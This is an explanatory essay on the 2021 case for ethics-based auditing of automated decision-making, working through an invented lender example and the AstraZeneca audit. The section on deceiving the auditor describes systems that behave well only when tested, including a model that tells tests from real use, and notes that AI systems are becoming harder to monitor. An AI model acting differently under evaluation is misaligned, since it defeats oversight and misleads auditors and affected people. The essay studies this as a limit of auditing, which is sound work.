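# The 2021 case for ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making, by Jakob Mökander, Luciano Floridi and colleagues

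## The paper and the audit it defines

Ethics-based auditing is a procedure for checking whether an organisation that uses software to make decisions about people follows stated ethical principles. Such software helps to decide who gets a loan, which job applicants a company considers and what diagnosis a patient receives. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) defined the procedure in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, argued that organisations should adopt it in addition to what the law requires, and set out its limits. Jakob Mökander, Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who wrote the paper, all worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford.

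Mökander, Floridi and their colleagues addressed the lack of ways to check whether AI systems followed the many ethical principles already published. By 2021 more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, had issued guidelines for ethical AI. These broadly agreed on five principles: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. But the guidelines gave developers no way to tell whether a particular system met these principles. A principle such as justice becomes a mechanical rule if read strictly and gives no guidance if read loosely. Software developers in one earlier interview study said that ethics mattered in principle but had little to do with the problems they faced at work. The guidelines were also voluntary, and companies had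 few incentives to make them testable.

That gap leaves room for two abuses, ethics shopping and ethics bluewashing, which Floridi (2019) described in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*. He warned that the growing number of guidelines was creating a "market of principles and values". Such a market allows ethics shopping, in which an organisation picks principles from different sources to justify what it already does. Outsiders then cannot compare two companies, because they cannot tell whether both follow the same standard. Ethics bluewashing is the digital version of greenwashing. An organisation makes unsubstantiated claims or takes superficial measures to appear more ethical than it is; Floridi's examples include setting up an advisory group that has no power. A company can do both by choosing principles that fit its current practice and advertising them without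 changing anything.

Floridi's remedy for ethics shopping was a shared public standard, and he pointed to the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which came from an expert group he belonged to. His remedy for bluewashing was public evidence. Auditing mainly supplies the second remedy, because an auditor can ask for the evidence behind a claim. It does less about ethics shopping, because the 2021 article allows an organisation to write its own principles and relies on those principles being open to criticism once they are public.

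### The article and its evidence

The article appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* on 6 July 2021 (volume 27, article 44), with Mökander as the main author. It is easily confused with a short commentary by Mökander and Floridi (2021), *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, which came out in *Minds and Machines* on 19 February 2021, one day after *Science and Engineering Ethics* received the longer manuscript. The commentary makes much the same case in outline, but refers to "AI systems". The article has four authors rather than two, proposes seven criteria for a good audit rather than five, and includes a literature review, which the commentary lacks. Both contain a table of 16 constraints on auditing, which the commentary printed first.

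For the review, Mökander and colleagues searched five databases for work published after 2011 that combined terms for auditing, for ethical qualities such as fairness, and for AI or algorithms. They included 122 articles and reports, then examined 10 frameworks and 8 tools. They define a framework as a protocol that sets out what to audit, who should do it and by which standard. The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is one. A tool is a conceptual model or software that measures or displays some property of a system, as IBM's AI Fairness 360 does for bias. They chose these 18 for being recent, relevant and produced by reputable organisations, but applying those criteria takes judgement, and another team might well have chosen differently.

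Mökander, Floridi and their colleagues did not try out an audit or follow any organisation through one. Readers can still judge the definitions on their merits, but all the claims about what auditing achieves are arguments based on other people's work. The researchers call the benefits potential and "far from being guaranteed".

### Automated decision-making systems

The authors prefer "automated decision-making system", or ADMS, to "AI" or "algorithm". They take their definition from a 2019 report by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, in which an ADMS consists of a decision model, the algorithm that turns the model into code, the data the code uses, and the whole environment in which people use the system. If a lender used software to score loan applications, for example, the ADMS would include the software, the applicants' records, the clerk who reads the score, and the lender's rule on whether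 the clerk may overturn it.

The article defines an ADMS somewhat inconsistently. Its first lines describe one as autonomous and self-learning, with little or no human intervention, which would exclude a fixed scoring formula or a program that only advises. But it later includes both, saying that the models range from simple decision trees to deep neural networks and that a human operator sometimes makes the final decision. Its argument depends on the broader definition, because a simple formula can harm an applicant as much as a sophisticated one.

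According to Mökander and colleagues, autonomy, complexity and scale, which are all matters of degree, make these systems hard to hold to account. People have traditionally traced a machine's actions to its user, owner or manufacturer. A system that adjusts its own behaviour weakens that link, because it may do things that none of them chose or foresaw. Complexity hides the cause of a particular result. In a neural network, there are so many layers of calculation between input and output that even the developers may be unable to say why one applicant failed. Companies also keep systems secret on purpose, but the paper sets that aside. Scale spreads the effects across borders and generations, which makes norms harder to agree on and to enforce.

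Automation also changes where ethical judgement takes place. A loan officer could once interpret the bank's policy when an unusual applicant came in. Once software applies the policy, most of that interpretation happens earlier, when somebody designs the system and decides how to use it. Mökander and colleagues argue that most serious errors come from flawed requirements, not coding mistakes. When something goes wrong, the lender's code may have done exactly what the specification required. They borrow the name "the fallacy of the broken part" for the tendency to respond to a failure by looking for a faulty component to repair. An audit must therefore examine the system's purpose, its actual effects and the aims of the people it affects, as well as the code.

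### What makes an audit ethics-based

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process in which someone assesses an entity's present or past behaviour for consistency with relevant principles or norms. Mökander, Floridi and colleagues credit this wording to a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers could make verifiable claims.

The "entity" can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. At the lender, an auditor might examine the manager who approved the software, the credit department or the scoring program, and Mökander and colleagues regard these options as complementary. The "relevant principles or norms" form the baseline, the stated principles against which the auditor measures behaviour. These can be the EU guidelines, the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI or the organisation's own principles, as long as they are coherent and justifiable.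 Mökander and colleagues do not specify who judges this, and they deliberately leave open the choice between rival principles. They argue that philosophers will not settle disagreements such as how to define fairness before companies start using these systems.

A government body, an outside contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside a large company can do the auditing, but the auditor must work outside the regular chain of command. Otherwise the auditor and the people under examination may collude, and after a failure nobody can tell whose job it was to prevent it. The independence required is only operational, so an internal team can qualify even though the company pays its salaries.

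In "ethics-based auditing" (EBA), "ethics-based" refers to the standard a system is audited against. Mökander, Floridi and colleagues avoid "ethical auditing" because it might suggest that the audit is conducted ethically or that auditors use automated systems ethically. EBA identifies the values a system already embodies and leaves managers to decide what to do about them, rather than trying to write ethics into code. Mökander and colleagues say that EBA is not morally good in itself, because an audit can succeed even if the principles it uses are poor.

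EBA is easy to confuse with codes of conduct, certification and legal compliance. An organisation can publish a code of conduct without following it, whereas an audit consists in demonstrating adherence. Certification ends in an official document from a third party that attests to a status or level of achievement. An audit can supply the grounds for a certificate, but an organisation may also audit itself for purely internal purposes. EBA differs from legal compliance in being "post-compliance", which means it concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires, since a lawful decision can still deserve scrutiny. Mökander, Floridi and colleagues call EBA soft because no statute imposes it, and formal because the organisation states, documents and communicates it officially.

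### Who does what

The organisation that designs or deploys the system remains accountable for how it behaves, and the organisation's management, not the auditor, has the main responsibility for making it ethically sound. The auditor verifies the organisation's claims about its processes and systems, and makes sure that enough documentation exists to answer questions from public authorities or people subject to the system's decisions. To do this, the auditor needs to be able to test the system on both typical and unusual cases. Regulators monitor organisations on behalf of the government and the people subject to the decisions, and can support voluntary audits with standard reporting formats and channels for sharing information.

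In their diagram of these roles, Mökander and colleagues show the auditor giving advice as well as objective review and assurance. Giving advice conflicts with independence, because an auditor who recommends a fix this year will have to judge it next year.

The authors want auditors to combine three types of examination, because organisations often use the available tools in isolation:

- A functionality audit looks at the reasons behind decisions. Why does the lender's software count length of employment, and why did the lender automate the decision at all?
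- A code audit reviews the source code, and might find that the program treats a blank income field as zero.
- An impact audit investigates what the outputs do to people: which effects occur, how severe they are and how often they happen.

A program can run without errors and still refuse people it should accept, and an auditor who read only the code could miss this. The auditor might find the pattern by looking at the program's effects, but be unable to explain it without also reading the code.

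### The eight steps, applied to a lender

Most of the frameworks under review follow the process of an impact assessment, which the article summarises in eight steps taken from the Information Accountability Foundation, a research body that works on data governance. The Foundation had developed its method for Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD). According to the PCPD's *Ethical Accountability Framework for Hong Kong, China*, published in 2018, 23 local organisations from banking, insurance, healthcare and other sectors commented on the drafts. Its companion document, *Data Stewardship Accountability, Data Impact Assessments and Oversight Models*, contains the Foundation's detailed questions, some of which help to fill in the steps for the lender. The lender's software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone below 60. All figures for the lender are invented.

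1. Describe the purpose of the system. The lender writes that the software predicts whether an applicant will repay a personal loan, and that it decides without a clerk. If the marketing department also uses the scores to choose whom to offer dearer credit, that is a further purpose and belongs in the description.

2. Define the standards or verifiable criteria. The lender has promised in public to treat like applicants alike, which nobody can test as it stands. It turns the promise into a criterion: among applicants with the same income and repayment record, approval rates for people in permanent jobs and people on short contracts may differ by at most five percentage points. The law where it operates does not ask for this.

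3. Disclose the process, with a full account of the data and the parties involved. The Foundation's questions sort data by origin. The applicant provides a declared income; the website observes how the applicant fills in the form; the lender derives a ratio of debt to income; and a credit agency infers a probability of default. The lender also names the agency and the firm that built the model.

4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment. The auditor goes through 10,000 past applications. Among comparable applicants the software approved 80% of those in permanent jobs and 62% of those on short contracts, a gap of 18 points. In a seaside town where most work is seasonal, the whole community has less access to credit.

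5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the mitigated risks justify using the system. In the Foundation's model the organisation rates the benefits, the risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards as 1, 3 or 5, and then decides to go ahead, to stop or to adjust. Benefits to the organisation itself stay out of the numerical rating, so the lender cannot offset a refused applicant's loss with its own profit. It keeps the software but sends short-contract applicants who score between 50 and 59 to a loan officer.

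6. Determine how far the system is reliable, safe and transparent. The auditor submits the same form twice, then tries an applicant with three employers. A code review shows that contract type is not an input. SHAP, a tool that calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction, accordingly reports nothing about it. But "months in current job" is an input, and people on short contracts have low values. Mökander and colleagues warn of this weakness: a tool that explains the intended inputs may fail to reveal that one of them is standing in for something else.

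7. Document the results and considerations. The report covers the gap, the stand-in variable and the loan-officer rule, and also why the lender settled on five points and not two, and who approved that.

8. Reflect and evaluate periodically. Six months later the gap is down to seven points. That still breaks the lender's own standard, so the developers remove the variable and retrain the model.

The order is awkward if taken literally, because the lender cannot weigh the risks properly in step 5 until it learns in step 6 how reliable the software is. It would probably have to return to step 5. The list also doesn't specify who performs each step. In the Foundation's 2018 model, the organisation carries out the assessment itself, and a separate reviewer, such as the internal audit group or a consulting firm, checks whether it did so with integrity and competence. The eight steps don't separate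 these roles, so a product team could complete them all alone. The result would be a self-assessment, without the independence that the article elsewhere requires of an audit.

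## How the audit is supposed to improve accountability, trust and design

An auditor reports what a lender's software does, but the lender's managers decide whether to change it. Mökander and colleagues still expect audits to help in three ways: by showing who is responsible for a decision, by making people more willing to trust automated systems, and by giving developers findings to use in the next version. They also list six "methodological advantages" of auditing, which they describe only as potential. Each relates mainly to one of these three claims.

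### Accountability

The argument about accountability starts from procedural regularity, which means people make and document decisions by the same known procedure each time. The organisation breaks its policy into tasks, gives each task to a particular person and records what that person decided. If the system later harms someone, an investigator can trace the harm through the record to the decision that caused it.

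Suppose a refused applicant complains to the lender. The record shows that the head of credit risk set the pass mark at 60, that a data scientist added "months in current job" two months later, and that nobody checked how the addition affected people on short contracts. Without the record, the head of credit risk and the data scientist could each say the program made the decision.

The audit record covers the human decisions around a model, so it can show who approved a neural network but not why the network refused a particular applicant. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they write that auditing reveals "(parts of) the causal chain". Those parts may be enough for accountability if whoever approves an opaque system also answers for its results.

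Two of the six advantages of auditing are that it can help allocate accountability through existing structures and can balance conflicts of interest. It connects executives who lack technical knowledge with the developers, and it can help civil courts redress harm. Conflicts of interest arise when, for example, a loan applicant wants an explanation but the lender wants to protect its software and its other customers' data. An authorised outside auditor can examine the confidential material without publishing it.

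Accountability requires more than finding the responsible person. Mökander and colleagues add that people who breach ethical norms must face proportional sanctions, and that whistle-blowers need somewhere to report their concerns. An auditor cannot dismiss a manager or award damages, so auditing improves accountability only if an employer, regulator or court is willing to act on the audit's record.

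### Public trust

The second claim, about trust, is partly economic. People who distrust automated systems may avoid even those that would do more good than harm, and society then loses the benefit. Mökander and colleagues argue that consistent procedures and good explanations raise trust and so reduce this underuse.

The explanations have to be selective and actionable. A refused applicant can act on being told that the lender would have approved her with £2,000 less debt, but not on a printout of the model's calculations. Even if the model is opaque, the lender can give this kind of explanation by comparing inputs with outputs. It can also compare the software's stated purpose with its measured results, or her case with similar ones.

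Another advantage that belongs under trust is what Mökander and colleagues call local alignment, the freedom to choose principles that suit a sector or country. They think an organisation's choice of fairness definition matters less than whether it publicly states and justifies that choice.

Mökander and Floridi made similar claims more briefly in an earlier commentary, where they claimed that auditing can help individuals learn why a system reached a decision and how to contest it, increase user satisfaction and enable growth. The article explains how these benefits are connected. Informing people is supposed to win their trust, and that trust is supposed to lead to economic growth, but each step needs its own evidence.

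There is good evidence of distrust. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans, and 55% of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence that companies would act responsibly when developing and using AI. According to polling cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Americans prefer evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct government testing. But people who want independent audits will not necessarily trust a system that passes one. Neither result shows that anyone avoided a good system, either.

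Research on certificates and labels is more relevant, since a label is roughly what the public would see of a successful audit, but the results are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, reviews several earlier studies. One from 2008 found that labels had no effect on trust, and one from 2024 found the same for AI certification labels. Work from 2020 suggested that labels raise trust but add nothing once a system is trustworthy enough. If so, labels would do least for the well-designed systems that Mökander and colleagues worry are underused. The most popular idea among interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) was a label from an unbiased third party, though the effect on trust seemed to depend on the audience.

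More trust is also not always better. If an audit made applicants trust the lender's software while the software still wrongly refused people, they would see less reason to challenge its decisions.

### Redesign

The third claim is that auditing improves design through repeated feedback. Developers should build qualities such as robustness into a system from the start, but they cannot foresee how it will behave in every setting where people use it. The auditor therefore keeps monitoring the outputs after launch and reports when the system causes harm or does something unexpected. The developers then change the system, and the auditor checks it again. In the invented example, the lender narrowed its approval gap from 18 points to seven this way.

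Auditing supports managers' decisions by telling them what a system is doing at all, which Mökander and colleagues think people must know before they can ask whether it is ethical. The remaining advantage is that auditing can relieve suffering by catching harm before it occurs. Developers can then intervene at three points. The lender could:

- change the data, by giving more weight to past borrowers on short contracts who repaid;
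- change the model, by requiring it to keep the approval gap under five points;
- change the output, by adjusting the pass mark afterwards.

The claim about design depends less on outsiders than the claims about accountability and trust, because a company can run the whole feedback loop itself. Managers still have to act on the findings, though, and a lender that profits from its current model may not change it.

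### Seven criteria for a good audit

Whether any of this happens depends partly on how the organisation designs the audit. Mökander and colleagues argue that a procedure must meet seven criteria to be feasible and effective:

- **Holistic.** The auditor treats the system as part of a wider social and technical setting. Nobody can call the lender's software biased without some knowledge of the alternatives, such as the loan officers it replaced.
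- **Traceable.** The organisation assigns responsibilities and documents decisions, so that somebody can follow them up.
- **Accountable.** The procedure helps to link unethical behaviour to proportional sanctions.
- **Strategic.** Ethical values match the organisation's policies, strategies and incentives. A credit manager whose bonus depends only on low defaults has little reason to care about the approval gap.
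- **Dialectic.** Auditor and organisation work together constructively, and the auditor makes sure that somebody asks the right questions and answers them adequately.
- **Continuous.** The auditor identifies, monitors, evaluates and communicates the system's effects over time.
- **Driving re-design.** The findings reach the developers and inform the next version.

The commentary's five criteria leave out "traceable" and "accountable", the two that matter most to the first claim.

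Mökander and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how strictly audits must meet their seven criteria. They write that procedures "must" meet them, but also that the criteria are aspirational, that few audits will satisfy all seven, and that imperfect audits can still make a real difference. They do not rank the criteria or set a minimum, so a company that can meet only four cannot tell from the list whether its audit is worth having.

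### A traceable audit need not be public

An audit is traceable if someone with access can follow how people designed, changed and approved the system. It is transparent to the public if outsiders can read what the auditor found. Mökander and colleagues want traceability in every case but not always public transparency, because full publication could expose personal data and trade secrets. They ask instead for "procedural transparency", which means that outsiders should know how the organisation makes and checks its decisions, even if they cannot see all the contents.

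The lender could therefore publish its five-point criterion, the name of its auditor and the steps of the audit, and keep the applicants' files and the code private. It is less clear whether it should also publish the 18-point gap. The figure reveals no personal data and hardly any trade secrets, but it is embarrassing, and a company could easily call embarrassing results confidential.

A private record may be enough for accountability inside the company, but an audit cannot build public trust if people never hear about it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) attributes much of the effect of audits to publicity, because companies improve their practices when a poor result can damage their reputation or cost them money. Most of that pressure is lost when an audit is confidential.

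### An auditor who is both independent and helpful

The "dialectic" criterion is also hard to reconcile with the independence the article requires of an auditor. Mökander and colleagues want auditors and system owners to develop methods together, because a standard questionnaire would miss what is specific to each system. But an auditor who has helped design the test has a stake in the result, and usually hopes the client will hire them again.

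To discourage lenient auditing, Mökander, Floridi and colleagues propose that both the auditor and the system's owner should lose their licences when a system fails. This would give auditors a reason to be strict, but it presupposes a body that issues licences, which a voluntary audit does not have. Mökander and colleagues also do not define failure, although they say immediately afterwards that it is difficult to guarantee that a system is fair. If auditors risked their licences over every unfair outcome, they might refuse the difficult clients, who need them most.

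### The AstraZeneca audit

The 2021 article did not test any of this. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed an audit at AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees that uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020, its board published principles requiring its use of data and AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. The audit, which took place in the last quarter of 2021, used these principles as its baseline.

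AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated the audit, and an outside firm carried it out. In the preprint, Mökander and Floridi call the firm a leading professional services company that they could not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not examine source code or datasets, or test any model. One employee complained, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

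The researchers observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for and went through the audit. They sat in on weekly online meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, taking notes instead of recording. Interviewees referred them to others, so the group was not a random sample of the staff.

AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and the researchers gained access to the company through that relationship. The University of Oxford administered and paid out the money. Mökander and Floridi disclose the arrangement and acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report what a partner wants to hear. They had also proposed this kind of auditing, which gave them a second reason to hope it would go well. Their report does include several findings that are awkward for the company and the method.

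#### What they found

AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems its principles covered. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to long-established methods. The company gave up on a definition and listed examples instead. An automated test that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial was in scope, but an ordinary statistical test in data analysis was not. The examples helped staff classify particular cases but did not produce a full inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and select projects for closer examination. This seriously weakens an independent audit, because a department could have withheld its worst project.

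Each business area ran its own AI governance and understood risk differently. Research staff tended to think of harm to patients, while commercial staff tended to think of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same checks for compliance with rules in every area, but adapting the open-ended questions about risk to each one.

AstraZeneca's rules called for robust and inclusive training data. The auditors could ask how staff had collected and cleaned the data for systems built in-house, but neither they nor the company could fully see what data suppliers had used. When asked about one system, an employee answered, "We don't have access to that data." If a company audits only the systems it builds itself, managers can avoid scrutiny by outsourcing sensitive projects. Mökander and Floridi suggest adding ethical criteria to the existing procurement process.

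The approaching audit prompted managers to talk to their teams about AstraZeneca's principles, and gave business areas a reason to set up ways of showing that they followed them. The company had spent more than six months writing the principles and another year spreading them, but parts of it still did not know about the document that explained how to apply them. Several interviewees worried that staff were concentrating too much on the audit itself, and one had to remind the team that the aim was "to do the right thing".

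The study also offers some support for a collaborative style of auditing. The auditors asked open questions instead of following a checklist, and the audit was most productive when they argued with the company's experts about how to measure properties such as fairness.

#### What it cost

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly three or four people working full-time. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) report in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* that AstraZeneca's employees worked those hours and that the auditor's fee was extra. Three of the five people who wrote that companion article worked for AstraZeneca. About four full-time staff had also been working on AI governance across the company. This was a light audit, and one that tested models would presumably have cost more.

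Both publications argue that companies nevertheless have a financial incentive, because fixing problems early is cheaper. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. But that estimate concerns coding faults, which this audit did not look for, and they report no savings at AstraZeneca.

### The three claims against the evidence

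The AstraZeneca study supports the claim about redesign best, though not quite in the form given in the 2021 article. People at the company changed how they worked because an audit was coming, whereas Mökander and colleagues had predicted that repeated findings would lead developers to alter their systems. A single audit could not show whether that happens. One employee said that working with the company's own AI ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing a system, but that is evidence for having an ethics team as much as for auditing.

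The evidence on accountability is thinner. The auditors checked whether sound procedures existed and whether people followed them, which is the first step in the argument. Mökander and Floridi did not trace any harmful decision back to the person responsible, so the later steps remain untested. AstraZeneca's own documents also might not reveal whether a supplier's training data had made a system unfair.

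The study could not test whether the audit affected public trust. The audit was meant for the company's own decision-makers, and the researchers did not ask patients or the public whether it changed their confidence.

Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system behaved better after AstraZeneca's audit; their stated aim was to describe the difficulties of auditing. They also conclude that an audit limited to an organisation's processes is "fundamentally unable" to verify what self-learning systems do over time. The 2021 article had called for an audit that combined the reasons for decisions with the code and the effects of the outputs. AstraZeneca's audit left out the code and the effects, so its results provide little evidence of how the full version would perform. In his review of the field, *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2024) concluded that the next step was to combine the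 different approaches into procedures that also examine how systems affect users, societies and the natural environment over time.

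## The limits the authors admit

AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 person-hours, and even then nobody could fully see the data that suppliers had used. Mökander and colleagues had warned in 2021 about both cost and access. They list 16 constraints on ethics-based auditing, in four groups:

| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | People disagree about ethical principles. Values conflict. Indirect effects are hard to measure. Simplified explanations lose information. |
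| Technical | Complex systems are hard to interpret. Audits can expose private data. Fixed checks suit fast-changing software badly. Tests may not predict behaviour in real use. |
| Economic and social | Audits may burden some sectors or groups unfairly. Ethical demands compete with innovation. Auditors can be deceived. Automated systems may change ideas of human dignity. Audits may reinforce existing power relations. |
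| Organisational and institutional | Nobody has settled who audits whom. Auditors may lack access or information. Systems cross national borders. |

Mökander and colleagues expect research to ease or change the technical constraints, which depend on the state of the technology. They think organisations can only manage the conceptual constraints, because no invention or political decision will easily remove them. They make no forecast for the other two groups of constraints, which depend on companies' incentives and on what the law can enforce.

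After the AstraZeneca study, Mökander (2023) revised the list to 18 constraints in his doctoral thesis. He kept all four technical constraints and no longer counted competition between ethics and innovation as a constraint. He added three that had come up at AstraZeneca: the difficulty of deciding which systems an audit covers, the cost of auditing, and employees' possible lack of interest in it.

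### Choosing between definitions of fairness

The literature that Mökander and colleagues reviewed contains more than six definitions of fairness, and some are incompatible. Even two of them can create difficulty for a lender. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the lender knows who would repay, 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second.

The lender could approve exactly those 90 people. Every creditworthy applicant in either group would then get a loan, which satisfies a definition of fairness called equality of opportunity. But the groups' approval rates would be 60% and 30%, which violates demographic parity, the requirement that both groups have the same rate.

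The lender could instead approve 45 people in each group, taking creditworthy applicants first. Approval rates would then be equal, but 15 creditworthy people in the first group would be refused loans, while 15 people in the second group would get loans they will default on. A creditworthy applicant would have a 75% chance of approval in the first group and a 100% chance in the second.

The conflict comes from the difference in repayment rates between the groups. Better software would not remove it, because the lender's predictions are already perfect and it makes 90 loans either way. An auditor can check either rule but cannot choose between them. The choice may depend on why the second group repays less often. If employers have long discriminated against its members, some people would accept the extra defaults for the sake of equal access. Others would point to the 15 reliable applicants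 who would no longer get loans, or to the harm that defaulting does to borrowers.

Mökander and colleagues suggest that the auditor should check whether the organisation identified the trade-off, weighed it and told people about it. The aim is a resolution that is "at least publicly defensible", even if imperfect. This is a modest aim, since a lender could publicly defend either rule. Caution doesn't settle such conflicts either. In their example, AstraZeneca has software for detecting how patients respond to particular drugs, and must balance the risk of harmful results against the lives the software could save.

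The remaining conceptual constraints concern measurement. If a lender refuses seasonal workers for years, some may leave town and local shops may close. An auditor can count the refusals but can hardly say how many closures they caused. Turning social life into numbers also removes local knowledge, such as the fact that a fisherman with no winter income has repaid every loan by June. Mökander and colleagues criticise tools that claim to express ethics mathematically for treating a social problem as a technical one. They also see a weakness in tools that check only minimum requirements, because these tools give companies little reason to do more.

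### Tests and real use

Auditors usually examine software under controlled conditions, where it may behave differently from how it does in use. A lender's program might perform well on 10,000 past applications and badly in a recession, when many applicants have just lost their jobs. Mökander and colleagues mention continuous monitoring and "live experimentation", in which developers release a new feature to users under controlled conditions and study its effects. Live experimentation gives better evidence than a laboratory test, but any mistakes harm real applicants.

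Frequent updates cause a related problem. Many developers use agile methods, working in short cycles and changing the software as customers' needs change. An auditor who examines the March version may learn little about the April one. Software that takes snapshots of a program during development can help the auditor keep up, but the auditor still cannot certify future versions.

Audits can also put people's privacy at risk. An outside auditor looking for unfair refusals may need thousands of applicants' financial records. Mökander and colleagues recommend giving such auditors privileged, secure access, but they noted in 2021 that most auditing schemes did not protect users' data from the auditors.

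### Deceiving the auditor

A test is even less reliable if the system behaves well only while someone is testing it. Mökander and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests. They count such deception as an economic and social constraint, since it depends on incentives. A dishonest lender could similarly program its software to recognise the auditor's test applications and apply a lower pass mark to them. The auditor might catch this by comparing the test results with decisions about real customers, but only if it had access to those decisions.

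People planned the deception at Volkswagen, but a model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two without anyone planning it. Such behaviour may also be getting harder to catch. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) reported that its pre-release tests of models indicated that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor had weakened.

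The organisation can also deceive the auditor without special software. In a sequel to the main article, subtitled *Intervention Points and Policy Implications*, Mökander and Axente (2021) point out that it may simply withhold information. They add that many auditing frameworks account for this to some extent, but fraud by managers can still go undetected.

### Language models, which have no single use

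The eight-step audit begins with the purpose of the system. That works for software with one purpose, such as scoring loan applications, but a large language model can translate a contract, write code or help with a diagnosis. Usually one company trains the model and others adapt it, so the auditor cannot assess every use in advance, and it is unclear which company is responsible when something goes wrong.

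Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, proposed auditing at three levels. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot for loan applicants on another company's model:

- In a governance audit, the auditor examines the company that developed the model. Does it have adequate procedures for managing quality and risk?
- In a model audit, the auditor tests the model itself after its initial training and before its release, for example for robustness, information security and truthfulness.
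- In an application audit, the auditor examines the bank's chatbot, including its effects on the people who use it.

The audit at each level uses findings from the others. If the bank's auditor found that the chatbot gave wrong answers about debt in Polish, the model's auditor could test the next version in Polish, and the governance auditor could check whether the developer acts on such reports. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues note that tools for each level already exist. They added a proposal for coordinating the levels, but did not try it out.

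The proposal is stricter about independence than the 2021 article, which allowed a company's own staff to audit it. In his thesis version, Mökander argues that independent third parties must carry out the audits at all three levels, because developers may have the wrong incentives and the models' capabilities are growing quickly. But neither version settles who these third parties should be.

Model audits also depend on whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A model may answer a set of factual questions correctly and still mislead people in conversation, so a high score for "truthfulness" can be falsely reassuring. No audit can address some harms. For example, Mökander thinks political reform is a better response than auditing if language models put translators out of work. He also expects governance audits to become less practical if many more organisations can train such models.

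### Costs and power

Mökander and colleagues warn that the costs of auditing could fall disproportionately on smaller companies, but they don't propose a way to share them. Mökander later cited estimates that providers of high-risk systems would spend roughly 10–14% of their development costs on showing that they meet the European Union's AI Act. The paper also warns that governments may impose licensing only on certain sectors, such as healthcare. Companies racing to release new products have little time to make them robust and ethical, and may not do so without oversight.

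Power is a harder problem than money, because companies know far more about their systems than public authorities do. They can use this advantage to obtain weaker standards, and an auditor who faithfully applies those weaker standards gives them authority. Even when an audit reveals a fault, a powerful company may be able to avoid correcting it. Mökander and Axente also warn of "ethics lobbying", in which companies use self-governance to delay or avoid necessary legislation. A company can use a voluntary audit this way by pointing to it as proof that no law is needed.

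The remaining social constraint is the least precise. The article's table lists it as automated systems challenging notions of human dignity, while the table in the earlier commentary by Mökander and Floridi lists it as these systems making it hard to know how to trigger audits. Mökander and colleagues partly connect the two in the article's text, where they note that automated systems influence people's preferences and that people tend to trust a machine's information over their own judgement. If customers get used to software making decisions about them without explanation, they may stop objecting, and an auditor who asks whether they find the practice acceptable will get a more favourable answer than before. The article singles out these effects for further research but does not explain how an auditor could detect them.

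### Who audits whom?

In 2021 no institution decided who was qualified to audit automated systems or checked the auditors' work. Mökander and colleagues doubt the objectivity of both internal auditors and professional services firms, although their definition of ethics-based auditing allows either to carry it out. They suggest a regulator to oversee both auditors and system owners. It might resemble the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies can sell them, instead of leaving courts to deal with the harm afterwards.

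A lender may also refuse to reveal its code because it is a trade secret, or may not have the information the auditor needs. If the lender does not record applicants' ethnicity, for example, the auditor cannot determine whether the software rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Some audits require more staff or computing power than the auditor has.

National borders add to these difficulties because a company can develop a system in one country and use it in another with different rules. If countries set their own standards, companies may move to the country with the least demanding ones, and governments may weaken their rules to attract them. Mökander and colleagues want countries to harmonise their rules but recognise that ethical standards differ between countries, so their audit lets organisations choose their own principles.

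### A voluntary audit that needs compulsion

Mökander and colleagues describe ethics-based auditing as voluntary, but they also call it "infeasible without strong regulatory compulsion or cooperation from system owners". The companies with the most to hide can refuse to cooperate. If regulators compel them, the audit is no longer voluntary, and the standards it enforces become legal requirements rather than something beyond them.

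The authors answer that regulators should keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions and should authorise independent agencies to conduct the audits. This would stop companies from taking over the role of the courts, but it does not explain what a regulator could punish. A lender that exceeds its own five-point limit on differences in approval rates may not have broken any law.

Mökander and Axente offer a better answer. They would let organisations decide whether to have an audit, but penalise those that publish inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information about their systems, with fines or even the loss of a licence to operate in a particular sector. They compare this to food labelling, where a company may sell food that contains meat but may not label it vegetarian. Similarly, a lender would not have to promise a five-point limit, but could not claim to meet it when the real gap was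 18 points.

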